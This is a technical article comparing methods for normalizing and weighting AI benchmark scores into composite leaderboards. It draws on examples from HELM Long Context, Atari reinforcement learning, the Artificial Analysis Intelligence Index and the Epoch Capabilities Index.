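|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Palmyra X5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Chance-corrected | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | Palmyra X5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Min–max | GPT-4.1 mini | Palmyra X5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| z-score | Palmyra X5 | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Error reduction against GPT-4.1 | Nova Premier | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Palmyra X5 |
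| Ratio to GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | Palmyra X5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Ratio to Nova Pro | Palmyra X5 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |

These changes mostly reorder near-ties. On raw means, only 0.010 separates second place from fifth, while the whole table spans 0.196. *Add or multiply?* (Tofallis, 2014) shows a larger jump when ranking six candidates on five criteria with fixed weights, using four common normalizations. One candidate came last under two of them and second under the other two.

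### Raw scores and guessing

Raw scores are the natural choice when all components share a unit and a point means the same on each. But Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) note in *The Benchmark Lottery* that because scores have a maximum, a simple average implicitly gives more weight to tasks with more headroom.

The same score can mean different things when some tests are multiple choice. A score of 50% is good on a hard test with open answers but no better than guessing on a test with two options. Chance correction sets the score from guessing to 0 and keeps a perfect score at 1. It multiplies score differences by 2 on a two-option test, by 1.33 on a four-option test and by 1.11 on a ten-option test, and leaves open-answer scores unchanged.

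Correcting En.MC scores for guessing changes second place on HELM Long Context. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 0.05 more than GPT-4.1 mini on En.MC but 0.061 less on the other four tests combined, so GPT-4.1 mini ranks second. Because each En.MC question has four options, the correction raises Gemini's lead on that test to 0.067, which moves it into second place.

Hugging Face adopted chance correction for its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024. In *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, it acknowledges that this meant "changing the weight assigned to each benchmark". On raw averages, the two hardest of the six benchmarks seemed to be a mathematics test and MMLU-Pro. After the correction, MMLU-Pro was replaced in that pair by GPQA, on which most models at the time did little better than guess.

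Alina Lozovskaia, one of the leaderboard's maintainers, says in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024) that the method gives more weight to benchmarks where models perform close to random. That is only roughly right, because the amount by which the method stretches a test's scale depends on how easy the test is to guess, whatever the models score. It stretches a ten-option test by 11% even if every model guesses, and a two-option test by 100% even if every model does well.

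How a leaderboard treats scores below chance can matter more than the rescaling itself. Hugging Face gives an example in which model A scores 0 on an open-answer test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the raw average, 26 to 25. Hugging Face treats both two-option results as practically zero, which puts B ahead by about 5 to 0. But the rescaling formula gives A a 4 and B a −20 on the two-option test, so A would still lead, by 2 to −5. B leads only if the leaderboard replaces negative scores with 0. Replacing them avoids penalizing a model for unlucky guesses, but models still gain from lucky ones.

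The correction also needs the right guessing rate. The leaderboard user ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that the correction assumed ten options for every MMLU-Pro question, although about 17% have between three and nine. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, avoids this problem by correcting each question separately and keeping negative scores. A right answer always scores 1, while a wrong answer scores −1 on a two-option question and −0.11 on a ten-option question, so the questions that are easiest to guess affect the average most.

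Researchers still use chance correction for small models, which often score near the guessing rate. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026), for example, reports CORE, the mean of 22 chance-corrected accuracies.

### Scaling by the models compared

Min–max scaling and z-scores both divide by a number calculated from the scores of the models being compared. Min–max scaling gives the best model on each component a 1 and the worst a 0. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science competitions, uses it because the competitions have different metrics, and lower is better on some of them. A z-score is how many standard deviations a model's score is above or below the average. *ScoringBench* (2026) averages z-scores over datasets to rank models that make predictions from tabular data.

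Both methods aim to give every component the same spread, and on HELM Long Context they come close to giving them equal influence. With z-scores, the influence shares are 22.1% for SQuAD, 21.6% for HotPotQA, 19.1% for En.MC, 18.8% for MRCR and 18.4% for En.Sum. The shares still differ because some tests correlate more strongly with the composite than others. A builder who wants each test's influence to match its announced 20% weight can nearly achieve that with z-scores, without adjusting any weights.

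The order changes because standardizing stretches the scores on some tests. Palmyra X5 moves up to second because its MRCR score is 1.7 standard deviations above average, an advantage that counts for less in a raw mean. GPT-4.1 mini drops to fourth because it is half a standard deviation below average on En.MC. The models in second to fifth place have average z-scores of 0.562, 0.551, 0.536 and 0.527, so their order is as fragile as before.

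Taking the scale from the model set has a price, which is that adding or removing one model can reorder the others. GPT-4.1 nano ranks tenth of eleven on raw means and is no competitor for second place. Under min–max, deleting it has this effect:

| Place | With GPT-4.1 nano | Without GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Second | GPT-4.1 mini (0.699) | Llama 4 Maverick (0.659) |
| Third | Palmyra X5 (0.692) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.656) |
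| Fourth | Llama 4 Maverick (0.690) | Palmyra X5 (0.655) |
| Fifth | Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.689) | GPT-4.1 mini (0.648) |

Removing GPT-4.1 nano raises the lowest SQuAD score from 0.56 to 0.59 and the lowest En.MC score from 0.72 to 0.79. The range therefore shrinks from 0.32 to 0.29 on SQuAD and from 0.25 to 0.18 on En.MC, while the other three ranges stay the same. One more correct answer out of 100 on En.MC now adds 0.056 to a model's normalized score on that test, up from 0.040. On SQuAD the gain rises only from 0.031 to 0.034. GPT-4.1 mini, which has the lowest En.MC score of the four remaining models, trails Llama 4 Maverick by 0.07 on that test. That gap is 0.28 normalized points with GPT-4.1 nano in the table and 0.39 without it.

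Z-scores have the same weakness. Before the deletion, they rank the models in the order Palmyra X5, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. After it, the first two swap places, and so do the last two. Removing a model doesn't change how raw means rank the others, a property voting theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Tofallis shows that removing some candidates can reverse the ranking of the rest. He scores five candidates on four criteria by dividing each value by the highest value for that criterion, and they rank A, B, C, D, E. When an employer draws up a shortlist without D and E, the two weakest, the same formula ranks the remaining three C, B, A. E had the highest value on the first criterion and D on the second, so removing them changed both divisors.

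A leaderboard that adds models every month is constantly exposed to this problem, and someone who trains a model could also exploit it. Under min–max scaling, submitting a deliberately bad model widens the range on the tests it fails, so differences between serious competitors on those tests count for less.

### Relative error reduction

Relative error reduction measures the share of a baseline model's errors that a new model removes. If the baseline scores 80% and the new model 85%, the new model has removed a quarter of the errors. The formula is the same as for chance correction, with the baseline's score in place of the guessing rate.

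de Vries, Wieling and Nissim (2023), in *DUMB*, proposed it for a set of nine Dutch language tests, for the reason that *skLEP* gives in its objection to simple averages, namely that a point is worth more where few errors remain. They chose BERTje, the first Dutch pre-trained language model, as a permanent baseline. A fixed baseline makes scores comparable between papers that test different models, which min–max and z-scores cannot do.

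Putting components on a common scale can also make one of them dominant. BERTje classifies 93.3% of book reviews correctly as positive or negative, while BERT base, an English model, classifies 79.6% correctly. BERT base therefore makes about three times as many errors as BERTje, which gives it a relative error reduction of −203.9%. Its average over all nine tests is −42.8%, and the book reviews account for more than half of that. Without them, its average would be about −23%.

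A high baseline score alone does not make a component dominate the composite. BERTje scores even higher on labelling parts of speech (97.8%) than on the book reviews, but all the models score between 97.4% and 98.4% on that task, so they stay fairly close together even after rescaling greatly magnifies their differences. On the book reviews, the baseline is strong and some models do very poorly.

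On HELM Long Context, GPT-4.1 would be a poor baseline for relative error reduction because it made only 3 errors in 100 on En.MC. Each additional error by another model would lower that model's En.MC result by about 33 percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini made 18 errors, so its relative error reduction would be −500%, and it would fall from second place to seventh. If GPT-4.1 had made 6 errors instead of 3, each additional error would count half as much. The standard error of a score of 97 out of 100 is 1.7 points, so most of the ranking would depend on an estimate that a few questions could change by half.

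With the weaker GPT-4.1 nano as the baseline, GPT-4.1 mini returns to the top five. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranks second, followed by Llama 4 Maverick, Palmyra X5 and GPT-4.1 mini.

### Ratios and the geometric mean

Another option is to divide each score by a reference system's score. Computer engineers have long compared machines this way, because the programs in a benchmark can take anywhere from seconds to hours to run.

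When ratios to a reference are averaged, the ranking can depend on which reference is used. Suppose computer A runs two programs in 10 and 40 seconds, and computer B runs each in 20 seconds. With A as the reference, B's running-time ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so B looks 25% slower than A. With B as the reference, A's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so A looks 25% slower than B.

The choice of reference model also changes the ranking in the HELM table. Dividing each score by GPT-4.1 nano's and averaging the ratios puts GPT-4.1 mini second with 1.361, just ahead of Palmyra X5 with 1.358. With Nova Pro as the reference, Palmyra X5 is second with 1.575 and GPT-4.1 mini is third with 1.543. Nova Pro scores 0.099 on MRCR, compared with GPT-4.1 nano's 0.170, so dividing by Nova Pro's score makes Palmyra X5's lead on MRCR look larger.

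Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that arithmetic means of normalized results lead to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean, which multiplies the $k$ scores and takes the $k$-th root:

$$G_m = (x_{m1} \times x_{m2} \times \dots \times x_{mk})^{1/k}.$$

Dividing every score by the reference's score on the same component divides every model's $G_m$ by the same number, the reference's geometric mean, so the order of the models is the same with any reference or none. On HELM Long Context, that order is GPT-4.1, Palmyra X5 (0.4286), GPT-4.1 mini (0.4278), Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.4213) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.4209). Deleting a model does not change the order of the rest.

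In a geometric mean, equal percentage improvements count equally, so raising one component's score from 0.10 to 0.11 helps as much as raising another's from 0.80 to 0.88. The components with the largest relative differences between models therefore have the most influence. On HELM Long Context, that component is MRCR, where the best score is 2.6 times the worst, compared with 1.35 times on En.MC.

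A consistent order can still be the wrong one for a given purpose. In the example of the two computers, the geometric mean is 20 seconds for both, but A needs 50 seconds to run both programs and B needs 40. Someone who has to run each program once should add up the times.

Multiplication also requires a scale with a meaningful zero. One score of 0 makes the product 0, and negative scores, which chance correction can produce, have no sensible geometric mean. Switching from success rates to error rates can reverse the order of two models. If every score in the HELM table is subtracted from 1 and models are ranked by the lowest geometric mean of these "errors", Gemini 2.0 Flash comes second and Palmyra X5 drops from second to sixth. Relative differences are now largest among small error rates, which gives En.MC more influence on the ranking. An arithmetic mean ranks the models the same way with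 scores or errors.

### Human scores and the Atari games

Scaling by human performance adds a second reference point. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error, used it for Atari video games, whose points have no common unit. The human-normalized score, as *EVaDE* (2025) defines it, is

$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}.$$

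A human-normalized game score is 0 for a program that presses buttons at random and 1 for a human. It has no upper limit, and it can become very large in games where the human reference is only a little better than random play, or where a program can keep collecting points long after a person would have stopped.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compared algorithms on 55 Atari games. On a scale where human level is 1, two of the algorithms, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, scored above 50 on the game James Bond. A score of 50 in one game adds 0.9 to the mean over 55 games, almost as much as playing all 55 at human level. Dehghani and colleagues name Atlantis as another game that dominated the mean.

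Many researchers had already switched to the median, the middle score in a ranking of all the games from worst to best. But the median ignores too much, since an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. Agarwal and colleagues also found that medians varied a great deal when researchers trained each algorithm only a few times.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" proposed the interquartile mean as an alternative to the mean and the median. This measure pools the scores from every run on every game, discards the highest and lowest quarters, and averages the rest. One extreme game cannot dominate it, and it varies less than the median because it uses half of the scores.

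Choosing between the mean and the interquartile mean can change which algorithm ranks higher. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) ran seven algorithms three times on each of 56 games. IMPALA-Macro had a higher mean score than plain IMPALA (18.01 to 16.55) but a lower interquartile mean (2.69 to 3.17). The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap for either measure, so noise between runs does not explain the reversal. IMPALA-Macro did better on a few games with very high scores and worse in the middle of the range.

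Researchers still use the interquartile mean to keep a few high scores from inflating the average. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports it on 26 Atari games, and names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as games that would otherwise have this effect.

The interquartile mean loses information by discarding the top and bottom quarters of scores, so an algorithm can get much worse on its worst games without lowering the result. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the optimality gap, the average amount by which an algorithm falls short of a target such as human level. Scores above the target don't offset shortfalls elsewhere. Some recent algorithms that did well on the median and interquartile mean ranked lower on the optimality gap because they did worse on games they had not mastered.

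Trimming also requires many scores on a comparable scale. On HELM Long Context, En.MC is the highest raw score for every model (tied with SQuAD for GPT-4.1 mini), and En.Sum is the lowest for eight of the eleven. Dropping each model's highest and lowest scores would therefore, for most models, leave an average of the other three tests.

### When equal spread magnifies trivial differences

Min–max and z-scores treat every spread as equally important, which is the main objection to them. In the made-up leaderboard of coding and reading, both methods make all five models tie. A model that solves 15 more coding problems out of 100 than its neighbour scores no higher overall, because the neighbour answers one more reading question out of 100.

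The problem is worst on nearly saturated tests, where much of the remaining spread may be due to luck. On En.MC, sampling 100 questions could account for up to about 30% of the variance between models, compared with about 17% on SQuAD. Z-scores stretch score differences on En.MC 1.7 times as much as those on SQuAD, whether the differences come from ability or luck. Min–max scaling can be even worse because it depends on only the two most extreme models, whose scores are the most likely to be partly due to luck.

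Tofallis tried to reproduce a British university guide's 2013 ranking of business schools, which averaged z-scores on four measures with supposedly equal weights. The London School of Economics came second in the guide but seventh in his calculation. The guide's compilers explained that they had reduced the weight of student satisfaction because its range was so compressed that tiny changes moved schools a long way in the ranking. Satisfaction scores ranged from 3.1 to 4.3 on a five-point scale, and the lowest was an outlier, four standard deviations below the mean.

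That repair leaves the published weights inaccurate, and it works only if somebody notices the problem. Tofallis found a simpler method, which was to multiply the four raw measures without normalizing them or changing the weights. This put 83 schools, on average, within one place of their position in the guide.

Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp (2024), in *Encoder vs Decoder*, keep the standard deviation as the unit but try to filter out differences due to noise. Their benchmark, ScandEval, tests language models in eight Germanic languages, ten times on each dataset. It sorts the models on each dataset from best to worst and penalises a model only if it is significantly worse, in a statistical test, than the model it is compared with. The penalty is the difference between their scores divided by the standard deviation across models.

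This stops tiny differences from counting just because all the models are close together. It does not help when a difference is real but unimportant. With enough questions, a reading score of 0.92 would test as significantly better than 0.91, and the division would enlarge that gap as before. Whether a point of reading matters as much as fifteen points of coding depends on what the composite is for.

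### Fixed scale ends

A builder can choose the ends of each scale in advance, on grounds that don't depend on which models are in the table. The lower end might be the score expected from guessing or the weakest performance that is still useful, and the upper end might be a perfect score or an expert's score. The formula is the same as in min–max scaling, but adding or removing a model no longer changes the other models' rescaled scores.

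En.Sum illustrates the difference. Even good summaries score far below 1 on it. Suppose a summary of the wrong novel scored 0.10 and a second human summary scored 0.30 (both figures are invented). Rescaling so that these two scores become 0 and 1 would multiply all differences on En.Sum by five. Min–max multiplies them by fifteen because it treats the gap between the best and worst of the eleven models as the full range of quality.

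Papers on Procgen, a set of 16 video games, usually divided each game's score by that of a standard algorithm, PPO, and a small share of the games then dominated the mean. Agarwal and colleagues similarly recommend scaling scores by each game's estimated minimum and maximum possible scores instead.

Current leaderboards use fixed ends as well. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. Most enter as plain rates between 0 and 1, such as the share of tasks a model completes. None is multiple choice, so guessing needs no correction. The exception is AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects with a weight of 15%. Its result is an Elo rating, a number based on pairwise comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis converts it with

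$$\frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000},$$

and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. It freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index, so later arrivals cannot change it.

Dividing by 2000 acts as a hidden weight. An extra 100 Elo points add 0.05 to the component and 0.0075 to the index. A model must complete another 7.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work and has a weight of 10%, to gain as much. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1000, each Elo point would count twice as much, with no change in the announced weights. The endpoints, 500 and 2500, are fixed, but they have little external justification because they are round numbers on a scale with no natural limits.

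Even fixed endpoints eventually have to change. Artificial Analysis may update its endpoints as models improve, so that scores still distinguish between them. Elo anchors change too. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reset another of its tests, GDPval-AA, so that human performance stood at 1000, but the current version instead sets the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scales each evaluation between a lower and an upper reference score, and replaced the upper one with scores from stronger models during development. It warns that totals are directly comparable only if they use the same references.

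For the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark instead of choosing endpoints. The curve relates a model's general capability to its expected score, and Epoch AI estimates all the curves and capabilities together. Each curve is flat near 0% and 100%, where a wide range of capabilities leads to almost the same score, so a small difference in scores there is weak evidence of which model is better. Z-scores would stretch such a difference anyway. However, the scale again depends on the model set, so a model's index value can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds other models, even if its own benchmark results stay the same.

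## Setting the weights

Normalization weights the components implicitly, and the builder then adds explicit weights. Builders choose these by counting items, using their judgment, solving for the weights that give each component the influence they want, or fitting a statistical model. Any of these methods can make one component dominate.

### Counting items

The simplest composite pools all the items and reports the share that a model gets right, so a component's weight is its share of the items. The alternative is to score each component separately and average the scores, which gives every component the same weight however many items it has. Suppose a composite covers a knowledge test with 1,000 questions and a coding test with 50 tasks:

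| Model | Knowledge | Coding | Pooled by item | Averaged by component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.790 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.786 | 0.84 |

Pooling gives the coding test a weight of 4.8%, so A's 20 extra correct answers on the knowledge test outweigh the 15 extra coding tasks B solved. Averaging counts each coding task as much as 20 knowledge questions, so B wins easily.

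Averaging the two scores is also noisier than pooling the items. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each item right on both tests, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points for its pooled score and 2.9 for its averaged score. The coding test contributes 95% of the error variance in the average, because a score on 50 tasks varies much more by chance than a score on 1,000 questions.

Pooling makes sense when the components test the same skill, since an item from one is then about as informative as an item from another. When they test different skills, the item counts mostly reflect how easy the items were to write or collect. Pooling HELM Capabilities, for instance, would give 25% each to MMLU-Pro, WildBench and Omni-MATH, 14% to IFEval and 11% to GPQA, and those weights would be hard to defend as a judgment of how much each skill matters.

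The users of a site sometimes set the item counts without meaning to. On LMArena, visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee et al., 2026) analysed 135,634 of these votes from 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, so developers' preferences had a large effect on the overall ranking. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and voters picked a winner for 79% of them even though the answers often hardly differed. The ranking of the models also varied by type of prompt.

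### Uneven results inside one benchmark

A single benchmark can have the same problem if it has more items on some subjects than on others. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called HARMONY to detect it. They computed it for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families: Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2.

Their method first sorts a benchmark's items into $k$ subdomains, grouping items on which a model makes similar predictions. Write $w_i$ for subdomain $i$'s share of the items, $a_i$ for the model's accuracy on it, and $\mu$ for the model's overall accuracy. Each subdomain then gets a mass

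$$p_i \propto w_i \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i - \mu}{b}\right)^2\right),$$

scaled so that the masses add up to 1. A subdomain has a small mass if it has few items or if the model's accuracy on it is far from the overall accuracy. HARMONY is the entropy of the masses, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

It equals 1 when all the masses are equal and approaches 0 when one subdomain has nearly all of the mass.

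To test whether low HARMONY values matter, Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed overly similar items from each benchmark and recomputed the models' accuracy. Accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks with high HARMONY, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. It shifted substantially, and often significantly, on PubMedQA, which tests medical knowledge. Part of this difference may come from the design, because they removed more items from benchmarks with low HARMONY.

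The formula has two limitations. First, HARMONY can be low even when a model is equally accurate on every subdomain. If three subdomains have 80%, 10% and 10% of the items, the model's overall accuracy equals its accuracy on each of them, yet HARMONY is only 0.58 because the sizes are unequal. Second, HARMONY can be the same for large and small differences in accuracy, because Uzunoğlu and colleagues set the bandwidth $b$ in proportion to the typical spread of the subdomain accuracies, with a minimum of 0.02. With three subdomains of equal size, accuracies of 10%, 50% and 90% give the same HARMONY (0.98) as accuracies of 48%, 50% and 52%. They recommend publishing HARMONY next to the overall accuracy, but a reader also needs the accuracy on each subdomain.

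### Weights by judgment

Most well-known composites use weights that somebody chose. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, current since November 2026, gives four categories 25% each and splits each category among two or three evaluations:

| Category | Evaluation | What it tests | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office projects | 91 | 15% |
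| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research workflows in a terminal | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics problems | 40 | 10% |
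| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual accuracy (10%) and not making up answers (5%) | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Reasoning and knowledge questions | 1,000 | 10% |

These weights have little to do with item counts. If every item counted equally, AA-Omniscience would make up 58% of the index and CritPt less than 1%. Under the actual weights, one CritPt problem affects the index 75 times as much as one AA-Omniscience question does through the accuracy score.

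Changing a test can have the same effect as changing its weight. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced an earlier version of CritPt with 40 of the 70 problems in the second version and kept the weight at 10%. It left out the 30 problems that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts. Among models that solve all 30, score differences are 1.75 times as large on the remaining 40 problems as on all 70, so using the subset has the same effect on their ranking as using the full set and raising its weight by 75% relative to the other tests.

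The categories also understate how much of the index depends on similar skills. The Coding category has a weight of only 25%, but FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science, which all test how well a model works on a computer through code or commands, add up to 40%. Adding AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench, where models also work through many steps with tools, brings the total to 60%.

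Tests that rank models similarly act as one heavy component. If all the scores in the index had the same spread and none were correlated, the three coding and terminal tests would account for 48% of the variance in the index. If those three were perfectly correlated with one another but still uncorrelated with the rest, they would account for 73%. The real figure is probably closer to their 40% weight, because most AI tests correlate with one another, which raises the other components' share too.

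Category scores show differences that can't be seen in a total. The machine-learning researcher Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on version 5.0 of the index, with 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General. A buyer who wants a model for scientific work would learn more from the Science score than from the total.

Judgments about weights also change. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of its Agents category, which covered multi-step tasks with tools, from 25% to 34%. In October it renamed the category Knowledge Work and returned to four equal parts. For single professions, Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* sets weights by how often a capability appears in the field's real-world tasks, which gives "agentic knowledge work" 30% of the Finance & Accounting Index. Frequency is a better reason than symmetry for choosing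 a weight, but it is a poor guide when a rare task can do great harm.

### Solving for the weights

A builder who knows how important each component should be can work backwards to the weights. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, give a formula for this. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the table of correlations between components and $\mathbf{t}$ the list of targets. The weights on the standardized scores are

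$$\mathbf{w} \propto \mathbf{R}^{-1}\mathbf{t}.$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $\mathbf{R}$ cancels the effect of the correlations, so each component's correlation with the composite is exactly proportional to its target. Beauducel and Kock define a component's contribution as the square of that correlation, so a builder who wants one component to contribute four times as much as another sets its target twice as high. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all the weights leaves the ranking unchanged.

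They tested the formula on simulated data with five components, two of which had double weight. In an ordinary weighted sum, these two contributed four times as much as the others only when all the correlations were nearly equal. With the new formula, they did so no matter how much the correlations varied.

For straight-line relationships, the squared correlation is the correlation ratio, so it differs from the influence share. HELM Long Context shows how much the choice of measure matters. These are the weights on standardized scores that make the five tests equally important by each measure:

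| Test | Equal influence shares | Equal correlations with the composite |
|---|---|---|
| RULER SQuAD | 18.1% | −37% |
| RULER HotPotQA | 18.6% | 6% |
| ∞Bench En.MC | 20.8% | 44% |
| ∞Bench En.Sum | 21.4% | 31% |
| OpenAI-MRCR | 21.2% | 56% |

Giving each test an equal share of influence requires only small changes from equal weights. Making each test correlate equally with the composite requires a negative weight on SQuAD, because SQuAD correlates so strongly with the other tests that its correlation with the composite would still be too high at a weight of zero. Under the equal-correlation weights, GPT-4.1 mini falls from second place to seventh and Llama 4 Scout rises from eighth to fourth.

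The formula also fails when a table has more components than models, because $\mathbf{R}$ then has no inverse. Beauducel and Kock's script avoids this failure by adding 0.000001 to each component's correlation with itself, but the resulting weights can depend heavily on that arbitrary number. This is a practical problem for AI leaderboards, which often have few models and many tests.

Solving for influence shares avoids negative weights, but both methods make the weights depend on which models are included. Adding a model changes the correlations, so the builder must either recalculate the weights, which can reorder the existing models, or keep them fixed and let the influence shares move away from their targets. Both methods also give a noisy test its full target influence.

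### Principal components

Principal component analysis derives the weights from the scores alone. It finds the weighted sum that spreads the models out the most, using weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. The second is the sum that spreads the models out the most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

The influence shares follow directly. If $v_j$ is the weight of component $j$ in the first principal component $C$, and $\lambda$ is the variance of $C$, the method guarantees that $\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, C) = \lambda v_j$. The influence share is therefore

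$$s_j = \frac{v_j\,\lambda v_j}{\lambda} = v_j^2.$$

A test that varies widely and agrees with the others gets a large weight, and squaring the weight increases its advantage. On HELM Long Context, the shares are:

| Test | Plain mean | First component, raw scores | First component, standardized scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER SQuAD | 33.6% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| RULER HotPotQA | 32.8% | 41.3% | 23.4% |
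| ∞Bench En.MC | 16.9% | 10.1% | 18.0% |
| OpenAI-MRCR | 11.9% | 5.2% | 17.6% |
| ∞Bench En.Sum | 4.8% | 0.8% | 16.5% |

With raw scores, the two RULER tests have 84% of the influence, up from 66% in the plain mean. Standardizing the scores first removes the advantage of a wide spread, so only agreement between tests matters. The RULER tests still have the most influence because they agree with each other. Adding a third test of the same kind would raise their combined share further, even though it would measure nothing new.

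The first component explains 75% of the variance in the standardized scores. That figure measures how closely the tests agree on this model set, not how well they cover the skills a user needs.

### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who may have taken different exams. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains that, in the standard model, the probability of a correct answer rises with ability along an S-shaped curve. Each item has a difficulty, which places its curve along the ability scale, and often a slope, which determines how sharply the curve rises.

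The Epoch Capabilities Index treats whole benchmarks as items. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Actual scores scatter around the expected one with standard deviation

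$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu_{m,b}(1-\mu_{m,b})},$$

so the scatter is largest in the middle of the scale and shrinks near 0 and 1. Each benchmark has its own noise level $\sigma_b$.

Models evaluated on overlapping sets of benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another, so Epoch AI can compare two models even if they have few benchmarks in common. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

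Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

A steep slope gives a benchmark influence in two ways. If all benchmarks were equally noisy, the capability estimate would settle approximately where

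$$\sum_b \alpha_b\,(\text{score}_{m,b} - \mu_{m,b}) = 0.$$

Each benchmark pulls the estimate up or down by its slope times the gap between the actual and expected score. Models that took the same benchmarks would rank by a weighted sum of their scores, with the slopes as weights, and a point on ARC-AGI would count 2.6 times as much as a point on WeirdML. Scores also spread more widely on ARC-AGI for models near its difficulty. Going from capability 140 to 150 adds 47 points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML. Multiplied together, the larger weight and wider spread make ARC-AGI about six times as influential as WeirdML in that range.

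Suppose a model scores 25% on ARC-AGI, which by itself implies a capability of about 140, and 76% on WeirdML, which implies about 160. With only these two results, the equation gives a capability of about 143. In the full index, the weights also depend on noise, and a benchmark with half the noise of another counts four times as much.

A benchmark with a steep slope loses its extra influence once models have passed its difficulty. Between capabilities of 165 and 175, the expected ARC-AGI score rises only from 98.4% to 99.8%, while the WeirdML score rises from 83% to 91%. In that range, WeirdML has more than twice the influence of ARC-AGI. So the index automatically shifts weight from saturated tests to harder ones, which a fixed weighted average can't do.

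On an S-shaped curve, a score of exactly 100% implies unlimited capability, so Epoch AI replaces any score above 99.9% with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cut-off affects the results. The cut-off could matter because, on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, an expected score of 99.99% requires 11 more capability points than one of 99.9%. A model's other results and the allowance for noise would reduce the effect on its index value.

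In autumn 2026, the index moved to its current Bayesian form, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change, better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that scores of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average. It gives a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

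Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174, beating the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra, by five points. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is roughly four months of progress.

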